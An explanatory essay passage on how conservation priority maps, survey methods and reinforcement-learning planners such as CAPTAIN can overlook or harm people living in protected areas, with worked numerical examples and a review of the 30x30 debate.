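Here s<sub>d</sub> is the rating for item d and p<sub>d</sub> is the number of pebbles it received. Someone who put five pebbles on farming and rated it 3 would get 3.75 points for farming, out of a possible total of 10.

The median score was 5.25. It rose slightly with income but had no detectable relationship with a standard poverty index covering health, schooling and living conditions. This may be partly because 95% of the households counted as poor on that index, which left little variation. More than 80% reported no benefit from the park to their income or well-being, and many mentioned displacement or lost access to land.

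Because the study has no comparison group, it can't show how these families would have fared without the park. It does show that a poverty index can leave out much of what people say matters to them. A matching study that uses such an index may therefore find no effect on poverty even when people's lives get better or worse in other ways.

### How an eviction can lower measured poverty

Even a perfect measure of welfare can mislead if the survey misses the people who lost most. For example, if a new park evicts the families living in a valley's forest and they move to a distant town, a later survey of the valley will not record their losses.

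| Group | Households | Income before | Income after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forest families, evicted | 40 | $600 | $200 |
| Farming families, who stay | 30 | $900 | $900 |
| Trading families, who stay | 30 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Before the park, 70 of the 100 households are poor and the average income is $960. A survey of the valley afterwards finds 60 households, of which 30 are poor, with an average income of $1,200. Measured poverty has fallen from 70% to 50% and average income has risen by 25%, although no household's income has increased.

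If a population has an average income of m, and a share s with an average income of a leaves, the average income of those who stay is (m − sa)/(1 − s). This is higher than m whenever the people who left were poorer than average.

Matching the park with a similar valley that has no park doesn't solve the problem. If poverty in that valley stays at 70%, the park appears to have cut poverty by 20 points. If the 40 evicted families, all poor, settle there instead of in a town, 110 of the valley's 140 households are poor, or 79%, and the apparent cut grows to about 29 points.

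If a survey reached all 100 original households, it would show an average income of $800, down by a sixth. But the poverty rate would still be 70%, because the forest families were already below the line and fell further. Researchers would have to measure how far below the line people are, as well as how many people are below it.

Few real parks evict 40% of the people in a survey area. More often, so few people lose income that the average barely changes. If 50 families out of 5,000 each lose $400 a year, the average falls by $4, which no household survey could detect. Some evicted people settle at the park's edge, as many Batwa did, and a survey there could include them.

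Evicted people missing from the data are therefore unlikely to explain the gains that Naidoo and colleagues found. Those gains were largest near multiple-use areas with tourism, where governments have less reason to remove people. If evictions explained the gains, poverty should also appear to fall near strict parks without tourists. Many neighbours of parks may be better off, as the study found, even if some families lost everything, as described in the court files.

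The Brazilian results are harder to interpret because den Braber and colleagues compared the same places in two censuses, not the same families. The large rise in income around strict protected areas could mean that residents prospered, that poorer residents left, or some of each. Jago and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by following households, though the survey lost some between visits. If the families who suffered most were the most likely to leave, the true harm in Ethiopia was larger than the estimate.

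### Judging a plan by average welfare

An optimizer scored on average income inside the valley would favor plans that evict the forest families, because removing them raises the score by $240 per remaining household. Removing the farming families as well would raise it by another $300. The program could learn that plans which clear certain places score better without any information about who is poor or why.

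One solution is to set the list of people before the decision and include all of them in the later average, wherever they live. In the example, the average then falls by $160, and the eviction lowers the score.

After this repair, losing track of people no longer improves the program's results, but one group's gains can still outweigh another's losses. Suppose tourism adds $300 to the income of each of the 60 households that stay. Together they gain $18,000 while the evicted families lose $16,000, so the average over the original 100 households rises by $20. The program would then favour the eviction even with complete and accurate data. To prevent that, a planner has to limit what any group can lose, or rule out removal without consent.

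The same data would help researchers reconcile the averages with the eviction record. They would need to list households before the government announces a boundary, including people without title and herders who are away for part of the year. They would then need to follow those who move and report results separately for people who lost homes, people who lost access and people who lost neither. Since evicted families may be a small share of the population, the survey would have to include more of them than a random sample would.

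Researchers will be unable to find some families, but they can report how much the missing families could change the result. In the valley, suppose a survey team found only the 60 remaining households, 30 of them poor. With 40 of the original 100 households missing, the team could report that between 30% and 70% of the original households were poor. That range is too wide to support a claim that the park reduced poverty, and the true figure is at its upper end.

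## Maps of who lives in priority areas

Household surveys can measure losses only after a government has acted. Population maps can give an earlier warning, because researchers can lay them over the land that a plan would select before anyone has drawn a boundary. They then add up the people in the selected squares:

N = Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>n<sub>i</sub>

As in Marxan's score, x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if square i is selected and 0 if not, and n<sub>i</sub> is the number of people the map places in that square. N is the number of people in the selected squares, not the number who will be displaced. Someone in the count might lose a home, gain legal title to it or notice no change.

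In most of these studies, n<sub>i</sub> plays no direct part in choosing the squares. The plan leaves people out, and researchers count them afterwards.

### Half the planet and a billion people

The Half Earth proposal calls for conserving half of the planet but doesn't say exactly which half. *Protecting half the planet could directly affect over one billion people* (Schleicher, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many people the proposal might affect. The study used Eric Dinerstein and colleagues' division of the world's land into 846 ecoregions. In each ecoregion, it kept the existing protected areas and added squares about 5 kilometres wide until half the ecoregion was covered. It started with the squares that had the lowest human footprint, an index that combines population density, farmland, roads and other pressures.

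Just over a billion people lived on the selected land, about 247 million of them in existing protected areas and 760 million in the added squares. Roughly 10% of the people in the added squares were in low-income countries. In crowded ecoregions, once no lightly used land was left, the rule selected more heavily used land, including, at the extreme, part of London.

Schleicher and colleagues count people as "directly affected" if they live inside the selected land. They consider their total conservative because they chose the least disturbed squares first and did not count people outside who might lose access to land they use.

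Dinerstein and others who had developed the scheme objected. In *Preserving nature does not require human displacement*, Vynne, Cajune and colleagues say they never proposed protecting half of every ecoregion, and that doing so is neither feasible nor desirable where farming feeds large populations. Their own maps had also excluded cities. But they wrongly say the study concluded that a billion people would be displaced.

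The supporters' objection about ecoregions greatly affects the count. Schleicher and colleagues' second scenario leaves out ecoregions with 20% or less of their natural habitat left, and the added squares then hold 170 million people instead of 760 million. More than three-quarters of the additional people therefore come from a reading of the proposal that its supporters reject.

Vynne and colleagues are less convincing when they write that India retains 12.3% of its natural land and that protecting it would avoid displacement. This assumes that natural land is empty, but more than 64,000 families still lived in the cores of India's tiger reserves in 2024. Excluding towns and farmland spares most people, but it makes the plan more likely to select land used by hunters and herders, as does a cost layer based on population density.

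### Why 30% can affect more people than 50%

Conservation plans that select land for its species, rather than selecting land with little human activity, can include much more crowded places. *The minimum land area requiring conservation attention to safeguard biodiversity* (Allan, Possingham and colleagues, 2022) combined important biodiversity areas, ecologically intact land, and the best additional places for representing species and ecoregions. Together, these covered at least 64 million square kilometres, or 44% of the world's land, where more than 1.8 billion people live.

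"Conservation attention" covers anything from a protected area to a land-use policy, so the 1.8 billion could include both a family whose pasture becomes a strict reserve and one whose government only limits logging nearby. According to Mongabay's *Latest plan for the planet calls for protecting 44% of land* (2022), the researchers accepted that treating people equitably would often require "compromise on the conservation side".

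A working group of about 30 researchers and practitioners then studied the 30×30 target. In *Social considerations are crucial to success*, Sandbrook, Albury-Smith and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the target doesn't specify how strict the rules should be or who should govern the areas. They also expected the best places for protecting the most species to be very different from the best places for delivering the most benefits to people.

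Fajardo, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Social implications of the 30×30 global conservation target*, tested this with three maps. Each starts with the 17.2% of land in existing protected and conserved areas and adds another 12.8%.

The biodiversity map was made with prioritizr, which selected areas to represent ecoregions and 30,635 species of land vertebrates as fully as possible. The selection had to include existing conservation areas and other sites of known importance for biodiversity.

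The second map selects land for ten benefits that nature provides, such as crop pollination, clean water and carbon storage. For some benefits, the ranking favors land that serves more people, so a forest that reduces flooding scores higher if many people live downstream. The optimization counts people as beneficiaries, but it does not count what the forest's residents might lose.

The third map selects Indigenous and traditional territories with little sign of roads, farming or other modification. These territories and the existing areas together covered 36% of the world's land, so Fajardo and colleagues removed squares at random until the total fell to 30%. They did this 100 times and averaged the results.

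| Map | Residents, including existing areas | Neighbours within 10 km | New residents with low development | Share of new residents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing areas only | 396 million | 1.15 billion | – | – |
| Biodiversity | 2.2 billion | 2.7 billion | 195 million | 11% |
| Nature's benefits | 1.0 billion | 2.3 billion | 118 million | About 20% |
| Indigenous and traditional territories | 517 million | 1.3 billion | 73 million | 61% |

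"Low development" means a score below 0.55 on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and health. The 20% follows from the other figures.

The biodiversity map covers 30% of the land, where 2.2 billion people live. That is about twice as many people as Schleicher and colleagues found when they covered half the land. Much of the difference comes from how the land was selected. Schleicher and colleagues looked for the least used land in each ecoregion, while the biodiversity map was drawn to cover species that existing reserves miss, many of which live near people. About a quarter of the world's population lives on the 12.8% of land the map would add.

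The two studies also use different data. Their estimates of how many people live in existing conservation areas differ, at 247 million and 396 million, partly because the later study covers newer areas and more types of conservation area. Differences between such studies may therefore reflect the data as well as the plans.

The three maps also select very different places, and only 4.7% of the newly selected land appears in all of them. A government that asks scientists for a single map of priority areas therefore leaves an important political choice to whoever sets the map's objective.

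The map of Indigenous and traditional territories would add the fewest residents, but most of them live in places with low development. Of the residents it would add in the tropics, 91% belong to households that gather wild plants or hunt, compared with 34% on the biodiversity map. A ban on using the land would be especially dangerous for them because they depend on it. The University of Cambridge's *Support local people to protect world’s nature, new report urges* (2026) reports the team's view that no approach is "socially optimal".

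Fajardo and colleagues count both residents and neighbours because either group may benefit or be harmed, but they do not predict which. The population count would be the same whether a territory was recognised, which could give its people a stronger claim against loggers, or turned into a strict state park, which could make their hunting a crime.

They conclude that the target's social aims can succeed only if most new areas on land are managed without strict, top-down protection. But they think some biodiversity aims may require strict protection in places. A global population count can't settle that conflict, because the answer depends on what a given species needs and what residents do.

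### What a population grid leaves out

A global population grid is partly an estimate. The main grid in the 2026 study starts with census totals and uses satellite maps of built-up land to estimate where people live. Suppose a census district has 1,000 people, 900 in a market town and 100 in hamlets under the forest canopy. If the satellite maps show only the town's buildings, the grid may put all 1,000 people there. The district's total would still be correct, but a plan that selects the forest would seem to affect nobody.

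The size of the squares causes another error. Fajardo and colleagues used squares of 25 square kilometres and treated a square as protected if existing conservation areas covered at least half of it. A town of 10,000 people therefore counts as living in a park if the park covers the other 60% of its square. But 300 people who live inside a park count at most as neighbours if the park covers only 40% of their square. These errors may partly cancel out across a continent, but they make the grid unreliable for any one village.

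Seasonal users are harder to count because the grid gives each square one population figure for the whole year. Even counting everyone within 10 kilometres of a dry-season pasture would miss a herding family whose census address is 80 kilometres away.

The grid also lacks information about tenure. In *Reflections from interdisciplinary research on the social implications of implementing 30×30* (Fajardo, Brockington and colleagues, 2025), members of the working group write that studying tenure, identity and governance requires national data or research on the ground.

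The group chose not to use some datasets on people who live near forests, because they missed people living inside the forest, who are harder to detect, and had no equivalent for other ecosystems. The group feared that a total built from them would misrepresent who depends on nature. For its livelihood estimates, the 2026 study instead used a model of wild harvesting based on more than 10,000 tropical households. That model covers only the tropics, so it excludes groups such as Arctic reindeer herders.

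The 2026 study got similar results with three other population datasets. This agreement supports the finding that hundreds of millions of people live in the selected areas. It is much weaker evidence about forest dwellers, because datasets that rely on the same censuses can all miss the same people.

More detailed maps can also expose sensitive locations. To avoid this, Fajardo and colleagues published their map in squares one degree wide, roughly 110 kilometres at the equator, although they had detailed boundaries for many Indigenous territories. A planner choosing sites would need better information, preferably from the communities themselves and on terms they accept.

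### The dispute over global priority maps

Knowing who lives in a priority area is of little use if funders look only at the priorities. This was a central worry in the dispute over the global restoration map in *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration* (Strassburg and colleagues, 2020). The paper ranks land that people had converted to other uses by its potential benefits for species and the climate and by the cost of restoring it. It estimates that restoring the top-ranked 15% of this land could avoid 60% of expected extinctions and absorb 299 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

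Much converted land is now farmland or pasture, so restoring it often means somebody has to farm less or differently. In *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people*, Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues (2022) argued that policymakers should not use the maps in their current form. They warned of displacement, less secure food supplies and damage to democratic decision-making. They also objected that choosing to optimize for biodiversity, carbon and cost was a value judgment.

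A program that measures cost by lost farm income can place projects on poor families' land, as the cheapest Mbaracayú plan would have done. Schultz and colleagues (2022) write in *Recognizing the equity implications of restoration priority maps* that global priority studies often favour concentrating restoration in the tropics and less often examine whether that would be fair.

Strassburg and colleagues acknowledged that their original study could not include "important socio-economic issues that could affect restoration prioritization", as quoted in Mongabay's *Who decides on priorities for ecosystem restoration* (2022). In a later reply to critics of their climate estimates, they called restoration's potential contributions "vast" and hoped the results would motivate "all relevant stakeholders" to act, as quoted in the Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *The risks of overstating the climate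 benefits of ecosystem restoration*.

This is a reasonable defence of the map as an argument for restoring more land, but it doesn't address the critics' worry that a busy official or investor will treat the map as a list of sites and never read the caveat. To learn how often that happens, researchers would have to trace funders' use of the map to particular projects and find out what happened to the people on that land.

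In a 2021 article, *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping*, Carina Wyborn and Megan Evans argued more broadly that global maps are of limited use to people making decisions about particular places, and that conservation needs more work rooted in local circumstances. Rebecca Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales*, which defends global analysis as a complement to local knowledge.

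Chaplin-Kramer later helped write the 2026 population study, and the working group takes a similar position in its reflections. The group accepts that global data often lack the detail needed for national and local decisions, but thinks they can reveal broad patterns and influence international policy. One member who had been sceptical came to appreciate "the power of aggregating information to tell a global story". But the people who made the maps are not the best judges of how useful they are, and local officials or residents might have judged them differently.

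The 2026 study partly supports both sides. It shows that the number of new residents could range from about 120 million to 1.8 billion depending on the choice of priority, which no village study could reveal. But Fajardo and colleagues found their data too poor even to compare countries, so a map based on such data shouldn't be used to decide which of a country's valleys becomes a park.

### Where 30×30 stands after Yerevan

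Governments completed their first global review of progress on biodiversity at a UN conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that, according to the review, countries will miss their 2030 targets unless they quickly step up action.

Conservation areas officially covered 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the sea in the 2024 report by Protected Planet, the global database of these areas. National commitments would raise worldwide coverage to roughly 23% by 2030, according to Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature*. Countries would still need another seven percentage points to reach 30%, and the remaining land may be more crowded or more contested than the land they have already offered.

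In Yerevan, countries approved the Sevan Guidelines, which Global Issues' *COP17* (2026) describes as operating rules for a new permanent body on Indigenous peoples and local communities. The body is meant to strengthen these groups' role in global biodiversity policy. A stronger role could improve the guidance governments receive, but rules for an international body don't give a village the power to refuse a park.

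Another dispute is over how Indigenous and traditional territories count towards the target. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity wants countries to recognise them as a separate route, equal to protected areas and other official conservation areas. In *Achieving 30x30* (August 2026), Lassen and Swiderska urged countries to finish guidelines that would work towards this. If a territory counts only once it becomes a state protected area, its people may have to accept new rules to gain recognition. A separate route could let them keep governing by their own rules, provided that national law protects their rights.

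Money is also short. Carbon Brief reports that developed countries missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year by 2025. Donors announced nearly $2 billion in new funding around the summit, but governments postponed key decisions on finance, as Grepinet (2026) reports in *Petites avancées et gros échecs*. This matters to residents because an underfunded agency can still draw a boundary even if it can't afford consultation, land surveys or compensation.

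### When the percentage becomes the goal

Area gets attention because it is the easiest part of the target to report. According to Dialogue Earth, the global review found that countries were most active on familiar, easily counted goals such as protected areas. Solid figures exist for only a handful of the 23 biodiversity targets, and there is little information on whether governments involve Indigenous peoples. According to the 2026 population study, only two of the 15 indicators in the monitoring framework are social.

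Even the figure for how much land is protected can be wrong. In Ethiopia, Jago and colleagues found that protected areas covered 9.4% of the country, while the global database showed 17%. The database included forests that were not protected areas, counted some areas twice, and retained others that the government had abolished or shrunk. Ethiopia would have to triple its actual network to reach 30%, but the conservation specialists Jago and colleagues surveyed preferred to improve existing areas.

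At the launch of the 2024 Protected Planet report, a speaker for UNEP, the UN's environment programme, warned that "we must not be seduced by bare numbers". The speaker said a country could add a percentage point to its protected area coverage by protecting marginal land while doing little for biodiversity.

The percentage can hide harm to people in the same way. Suppose a country needs to protect two more percentage points of its area by 2030. It could protect a remote icefield, recognise a territory whose people want recognition, or evict herders from a grassland. If the three places are the same size, each adds two points. The icefield may do little for threatened species, and recognising the territory may take years of mapping and negotiation. A minister could find the eviction quickest, particularly if the herders have no registered title to the land.

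Fajardo and colleagues warn against rushing to meet the area goal at the expense of the social ones, because free, prior and informed consent takes time and money. They suggest using indicators that countries have already approved for other biodiversity targets, including measures of tenure, participation and access to justice. They also recommend assessing social effects at individual sites. A country that reported these results for each new area would have to show how much land it took and how it treated the herders.

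## AI planners for land and water

Marxan, Zonation and prioritizr normally produce a plan for a single moment. But governments create reserves over many years, while roads, farms and a changing climate alter the land that is still unprotected. With reinforcement learning, researchers can train a program to make a series of decisions, each based on what has changed since the last. Its choices depend on what the reward measures and what the training simulation includes, and either may leave out people.

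### How CAPTAIN works

In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) introduced CAPTAIN, which trains on a simulated landscape divided into cells. Each cell contains individuals of many species, which die, are replaced and spread to other cells. Human disturbance increases over time, killing more of the sensitive species and reducing the number of individuals a cell can support. The climate also changes.

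At each step, the program receives a summary of every protection unit, a block of 5 by 5 cells. The summary includes how many of the unit's species have no protection elsewhere, how many are rare, and what the unit costs relative to the remaining budget. A small neural network converts these numbers into a probability of protecting each unit.

When the program protects a unit, it pays the cost from its budget. Disturbance there immediately falls to a low level and stays there, although climate change continues. The reward is the total value of the species that survive. If every species has the same value, the reward rises with the number that survive. A planner can instead value species by their timber price, for example, or reward the program for the area it protects.

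Training makes small random changes to the network, runs a full simulation with each altered version, and shifts the network towards the versions that received higher rewards. In an interview with The Conversation, Silvestro compares this to playing a video game many times.

The simulation models human disturbance but not the people who cause it. A mine and a village's gardens can have the same disturbance value, and protecting the unit removes either one with no one losing a home or an income. In a real forest, reducing disturbance may mean that a family has to stop farming. The simulation counts the benefit to species but cannot record the family's loss.

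### Tests against Marxan and in Madagascar

Silvestro and colleagues compared CAPTAIN with Marxan on 250 simulated landscapes. When both programs had to spend the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN outperformed Marxan in 64% of cases, with an average improvement of 9.2% in preventing species loss. When both could add one unit at a time and CAPTAIN received new data at each step, it did better in 77.2% of cases and reduced species loss by 18.5% on average.

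The comparison favoured CAPTAIN in some ways. It had been trained on the same sort of landscape, and its usual task is to prevent losses within a budget. Marxan normally looks for the cheapest way to meet fixed targets, so the researchers had to add a penalty for overspending. They also didn't test an exact solver, though Schuster and colleagues had already found that one could produce cheaper plans than Marxan.

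The researchers tested CAPTAIN and Marxan on real data, using a map of 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The map had 22,394 units of 5 by 5 kilometres. The budget was enough to protect at most 10% of the units, and the target was to protect 10% of each species' range. They repeated the test 50 times, varying which species had survived in disturbed places. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of the repetitions, and Marxan did so in no more than 2%.

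Both programs used the same cost layer, which set each unit's cost in proportion to human disturbance. Suppose thirty families clear small plots in a block of forest with a disturbance value of 0.1, while a block beside a town has a value of 0.8. The town block would cost eight times as much, so the program would tend to select the families' forest. Disturbance measures how much people have changed a place, but a family can depend entirely on land it has barely changed. In Madagascar's eastern forests, such families lost more than a quarter of their income under rules that predate CAPTAIN.

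CAPTAIN's better score therefore doesn't show that its plan would be better for residents. The plan might even affect them more if CAPTAIN found cheap, lightly used land more reliably. To find out, researchers would have to compare the programs' maps with records of where people live and farm.

### What happened when the reward was area

In another experiment, Silvestro and colleagues rewarded CAPTAIN for the number of cells it protected, whatever lived there. By buying the cheapest cells, it protected 27.6% more than a policy that chose at random, but it lost 13.6% more species on average. The results varied so much between simulations that the difference in species loss was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that protecting more land this way brought no reliable benefit for species.

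This is a practical example of the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, though here the reward omitted species instead of people. The result was probably poor because cheap cells faced little disturbance, so protecting them prevented few extinctions.

A policy trained with a reward based on commercial value had a similar weakness. It saved the most valuable species but reduced the number of species lost by only 10.9% compared with random choice. The policy trained to save as many species as possible did better by 26%.

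### A new version for New Zealand's seas

In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) described a successor to CAPTAIN and tested it on data for 583 marine species around New Zealand, with a budget of 17,000 cells. The program used maps of suitable habitat, a projection of how climate change would alter that habitat, and each species' category on the Red List, the main international list of extinction risk.

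The original reward combined changes in extinction risk with a penalty for cost. The new reward compares the ecological value of the cells just selected with the average value of the cells still available, so random choices score about zero. A separate rule limits how many cells can be selected. The new reward has no term for what fishers would lose, although New Zealand law recognises Māori customary fishing rights.

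The researchers compared several versions by how many species the model placed in each risk category at the end.

| Version | Least Concern | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Original training, 1,000 cells at a time | 532 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Original training, 50 cells at a time | 545 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
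| New training, 50 cells at a time | 530 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| New training with a forecast of the range of outcomes | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, trained only on the worst quarter of runs | 548 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

All the versions did far better than no protection. Both the new training method and the original rescued the last Endangered species, though the original did so only once it selected 50 cells at a time. The main advantage of the new method was that it took about 19 hours of computing instead of 58.

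Quintero Ossa and colleagues write that training on the worst quarter of runs improved no measure. Their table is less clear, since the version trained this way had fewer Near Threatened and Vulnerable species but two Endangered ones. Each version was trained only once, so these small differences may be due to chance. The results for each version were also exactly the same under all ten disturbance patterns, so the simulated disturbances were too mild to create a worst case.

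The versions differed more in where they put the reserves. The map from the version that forecast a range of outcomes differed by 48% from the maps of the two 50-cell versions without a forecast, although all three had similar results for species. A technical choice that seems to have nothing to do with people could therefore determine which fishers lose their fishing grounds. But when several plans are about equally good for species, a planner could choose the one that harms people least.

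The researchers acknowledge that turning a plan into real reserves involves "legal, political, and stakeholder processes the model does not represent". They intend the program to inform decision-makers, not to act on its own.

### Replacing a shoreline with trees

CAPTAIN selects places to protect, but similar programs can also allocate land that people already use. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, Yao (2026) trained one on a map of a square 25 kilometres wide on the lake's western shore. Crops cover about a quarter of the square and buildings about 8%.

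The program can convert crops, buildings, trees, pasture and bare ground into one another. Its reward adds up an estimated value for each type of land, from $332 per hectare a year for crops to zero for bare ground. It also includes bonuses for keeping similar uses together and for planting trees beside the water, and penalties for crops and buildings there. In the final plan, trees replaced some of the crops and buildings along the shore.

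This could reduce pollution in the lake. But a building on the shore may be somebody's house, and the reward has no term for its residents or for who owns the land. The model marks water and wetlands as "protected", so the program can't alter them, but it doesn't protect homes. Yao presents the program as a proof of concept, and nobody has removed a house because of it.

The plan also depends heavily on the assumed values. Crops are worth the most only because the study raises their value by 35% to represent regenerative farming. Without that increase, buildings are worth more. When the program trained without either the increase or the bonuses and penalties for location, it spread buildings widely across the map.

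One of the model's safeguards stops the simulation if too much of the water that evaporates from soil and plants is lost, but the study set the permitted loss at 100%, so the limit could never take effect. A planner could likewise set a limit on people's losses too high to take effect and still list it among the model's protections.

A much simpler rule, which always made the change with the largest immediate gain, beat the trained program on all 24 test maps. The program achieved about 66% of the simple rule's average gain. Yao suggests this was partly because the program wasn't given the water's location, although its reward depended on it. Planners could make the same mistake with people by penalising harm to a village without giving the program the village's location.

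Other planners leave residents out even when the research is about fairness or human preferences. In a test in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fairness means a balance between sea otters and the abalone they eat. *VORTEX* (2025), which uses a language model to add human preferences to a program's reward, includes a simulated park with 400 patrol areas. The simulation describes each area by its animal density, how hard it is to reach, and whether it is secure or at risk, for example because of signs of poaching. It doesn't record whether people live there or have a right to hunt.

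### Turning residents' views into a reward

CAPTAIN's developers acknowledge that it lacks a good way to include local needs and preferences. In the 2026 proposal *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues set out how to add them. The program would first make a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Residents and other stakeholders would respond to the plan, and the program would train again with a reward that includes their responses. Planners would repeat this until they reached a satisfactory plan.

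In essence, the new reward is:

R = R<sub>standard</sub> + αR<sub>human</sub>

R<sub>standard</sub> covers the biological goals and costs, R<sub>human</sub> measures how well a plan matches people's feedback, and α is the weight that planners give the feedback. If α is zero, the feedback has no effect.

People could give feedback by choosing between two plans. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, then assigns each plan a score r so that the probability of someone preferring A to B is:

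P(A over B) = e<sup>r<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>r<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>B</sub></sup>)

If residents choose A 73% of the time, A's score is about 1 higher than B's. The formula depends only on this difference, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73% as −8 and −9. The answers therefore can't show whether residents like both plans or would reject both. The survey of Australian cattle ranchers had a similar problem, because ranchers couldn't choose to keep their land and decline the program. Planners could largely solve this problem by including "no reserve here" among the choices.

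Residents could also mark places on a map, such as a hunting ground or a sacred site. The software would smooth these marks into a continuous surface of rewards or penalties. That makes sense when people mark a general area, but it could blur a boundary that residents know exactly. A grove that nobody may enter would carry a high penalty, but the program could still select it if doing so improved the rest of the score enough.

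Finally, people could explain their preferences in their own words, and a language model could turn those written or spoken comments into numbers. But "we would rather you chose another valley" and "you do not have our permission" have different consequences, and the numbers might not preserve that difference. Someone should read the original comments before a government acts on the numbers.

### The average or the worst-off group

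Residents often disagree, so planners need a way to combine their scores. Silvestro and colleagues warn that a simple approach could favour whoever is loudest, easiest to reach or most comfortable with computers. They first consider a weighted average in which vulnerable or previously displaced groups count for more. But an average can still be high when one group is miserable, if the other groups are satisfied enough.

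Suppose farmers, fishers and herders each rate two plans from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Farmers | Fishers | Herders | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| South | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

The North plan has the better average if every group counts equally, but the South plan wins if the choice depends only on the worst-off group. The South plan would also win on a weighted average if planners gave the herders more than 43% of the total weight and divided the rest equally between the other two groups.

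The proposal chooses the worst-off rule, which it takes from research on language models. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) explain why a single reward can fail minorities. Training one reward to represent everyone averages the groups' preferences in proportion to their size. If a group with distinct enough preferences makes up a share η of the population, the gap between what it wants and what it gets is at least some constant times (1 − η). Other things being equal, this minimum gap is almost twice as large for a group with 5% of the population as for a group with half.

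They also tested this on a small language model. Most of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews, and a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward learned to write positive reviews but ignored the request for brevity. With their method, the program learns a separate reward for each group and then maximises the lowest:

maximise over plans: min<sub>i</sub> R<sub>i</sub>

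Choosing the plan whose lowest score is highest protects minorities better than choosing by average score, but only if scores mean the same thing for every group. Planners cannot establish this from the groups' choices between plans. If planners added 0.6 to both of the herders' scores, the herders would still prefer the South plan by 0.4. But the lowest scores would become 0.7 for the North plan and 0.6 for the South, so planners would switch to the North plan, which the herders like less. Planners would need a common reference point, such as each group's present situation, and the groups would have to agree on it.

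The rule can also give a group a reason to exaggerate its dissatisfaction, because the lowest score decides the result. And it protects only groups that planners have listed. If the herders were away during the workshops, the calculation would omit their score, and the North plan would win with a lowest score of 0.9.

*MPO* (2025), another paper on language models, adds that learning several rewards can make training unstable and require a lot of computing power. The computing power may matter less for CAPTAIN because its models are tiny by current standards. It is not yet known whether its training would stay stable if it included the views of real communities.

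### When a group refuses

A group that refuses a reserve gives it the lowest possible score, but that score is only one number in a sum. Suppose the best plan for species scores 10 on the standard reward and takes land from a village that has refused. Another plan scores 7 and leaves the village alone. If the village's satisfaction is 0 under the first plan and 1 under the second, the program chooses the second only when α is greater than 3.

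If surveyors then find a rare frog on the village's land and the first plan's score rises to 12, α has to be greater than 5 for the refusal to outweigh it. A large enough gain for species can outweigh the refusal at any finite α. The planners may call this weight a preference, but it lets the village's refusal be traded off against gains for species, as households were in the six-parcel example.

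The worst-off rule does not solve this problem. If its result enters the reward with a finite weight, biological gains can still outweigh it. If two villages had both refused and every available plan used one village's land, even a program that considered only the worst-off group would still return a plan. The lowest score would be 0 under every plan, and the rule cannot reject them all. If both villages were locked out instead, an integer program would have no solution.

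Silvestro and colleagues suggest that higher weights could help uphold Indigenous sovereignty. A higher weight gives a people more influence over a decision, but sovereignty would let them make it. The proposal also has the program return a set of plans for people to discuss, which fits better with consent, provided that the discussion can end in a refusal. Silvestro and colleagues do not describe a veto or specify who decides when a plan is satisfactory.

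The weight α could still help planners choose among plans that residents are willing to accept. Planners could run the program with many values of α and publish the value at which each place enters or leaves the plan. Villagers could then see how much weight their views needed for the program to leave their land out of the plan.

The developers also recognise that residents may want something in return, such as tourism income, better health care or stronger property rights, and propose including these benefits in the human part of the reward. But if residents rate a plan highly because they expect a clinic, the rating is valid only if somebody builds the clinic. Residents should be asked in a later round of feedback whether the promises were kept before their earlier approval is treated as lasting.

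### Simulated residents

Before asking real communities, Silvestro and colleagues want to test the system with language models that play local officials and community representatives. These simulated residents would help researchers compare forms of feedback, find out how much feedback it takes to change a plan, and see how the system handles contradictory answers.

The developers say that simulated feedback cannot reproduce people's authority or experience, and that Indigenous knowledge is poorly represented in the text used to train commercial language models. They would use the simulations only to check the software, "never as a substitute for genuine stakeholder engagement".

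That limit matters because consent has to come from the people who hold the rights. A language model might predict a community's answer correctly, but it would have no authority to give that answer. Testing with simulated residents also carries a less obvious risk. If researchers use them to decide how much feedback is needed to change a plan, before meeting the real residents, a hamlet of twelve families may never produce enough to change it.

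The proposal reports no trial with a real community. It describes workshops and surveys in local languages as future work, and suggests that conservation organisations, universities or civil society groups run them as neutral facilitators. A conservation organisation may not seem neutral to people evicted by earlier conservation projects, so residents should have a say in who runs the process.

### The case for AI planners, and who controls them

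The best argument for AI planners is that conditions change and most conservation agencies can't afford to keep their plans up to date. Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* that most conservation areas lack funding, staff and equipment. A program that updates plans cheaply could help a small agency make better use of what it has.

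CAPTAIN's simulations suggest that the updates don't need perfect data. With complete surveys at every step, CAPTAIN did 26% better than random choice at protecting species. With simple records of which species were present, including errors typical of volunteer surveys, it did 24.9% better. With only a single complete survey at the start, it did 20% better. Regular records from residents might therefore be more useful than one expensive expedition, if residents are willing to share them.

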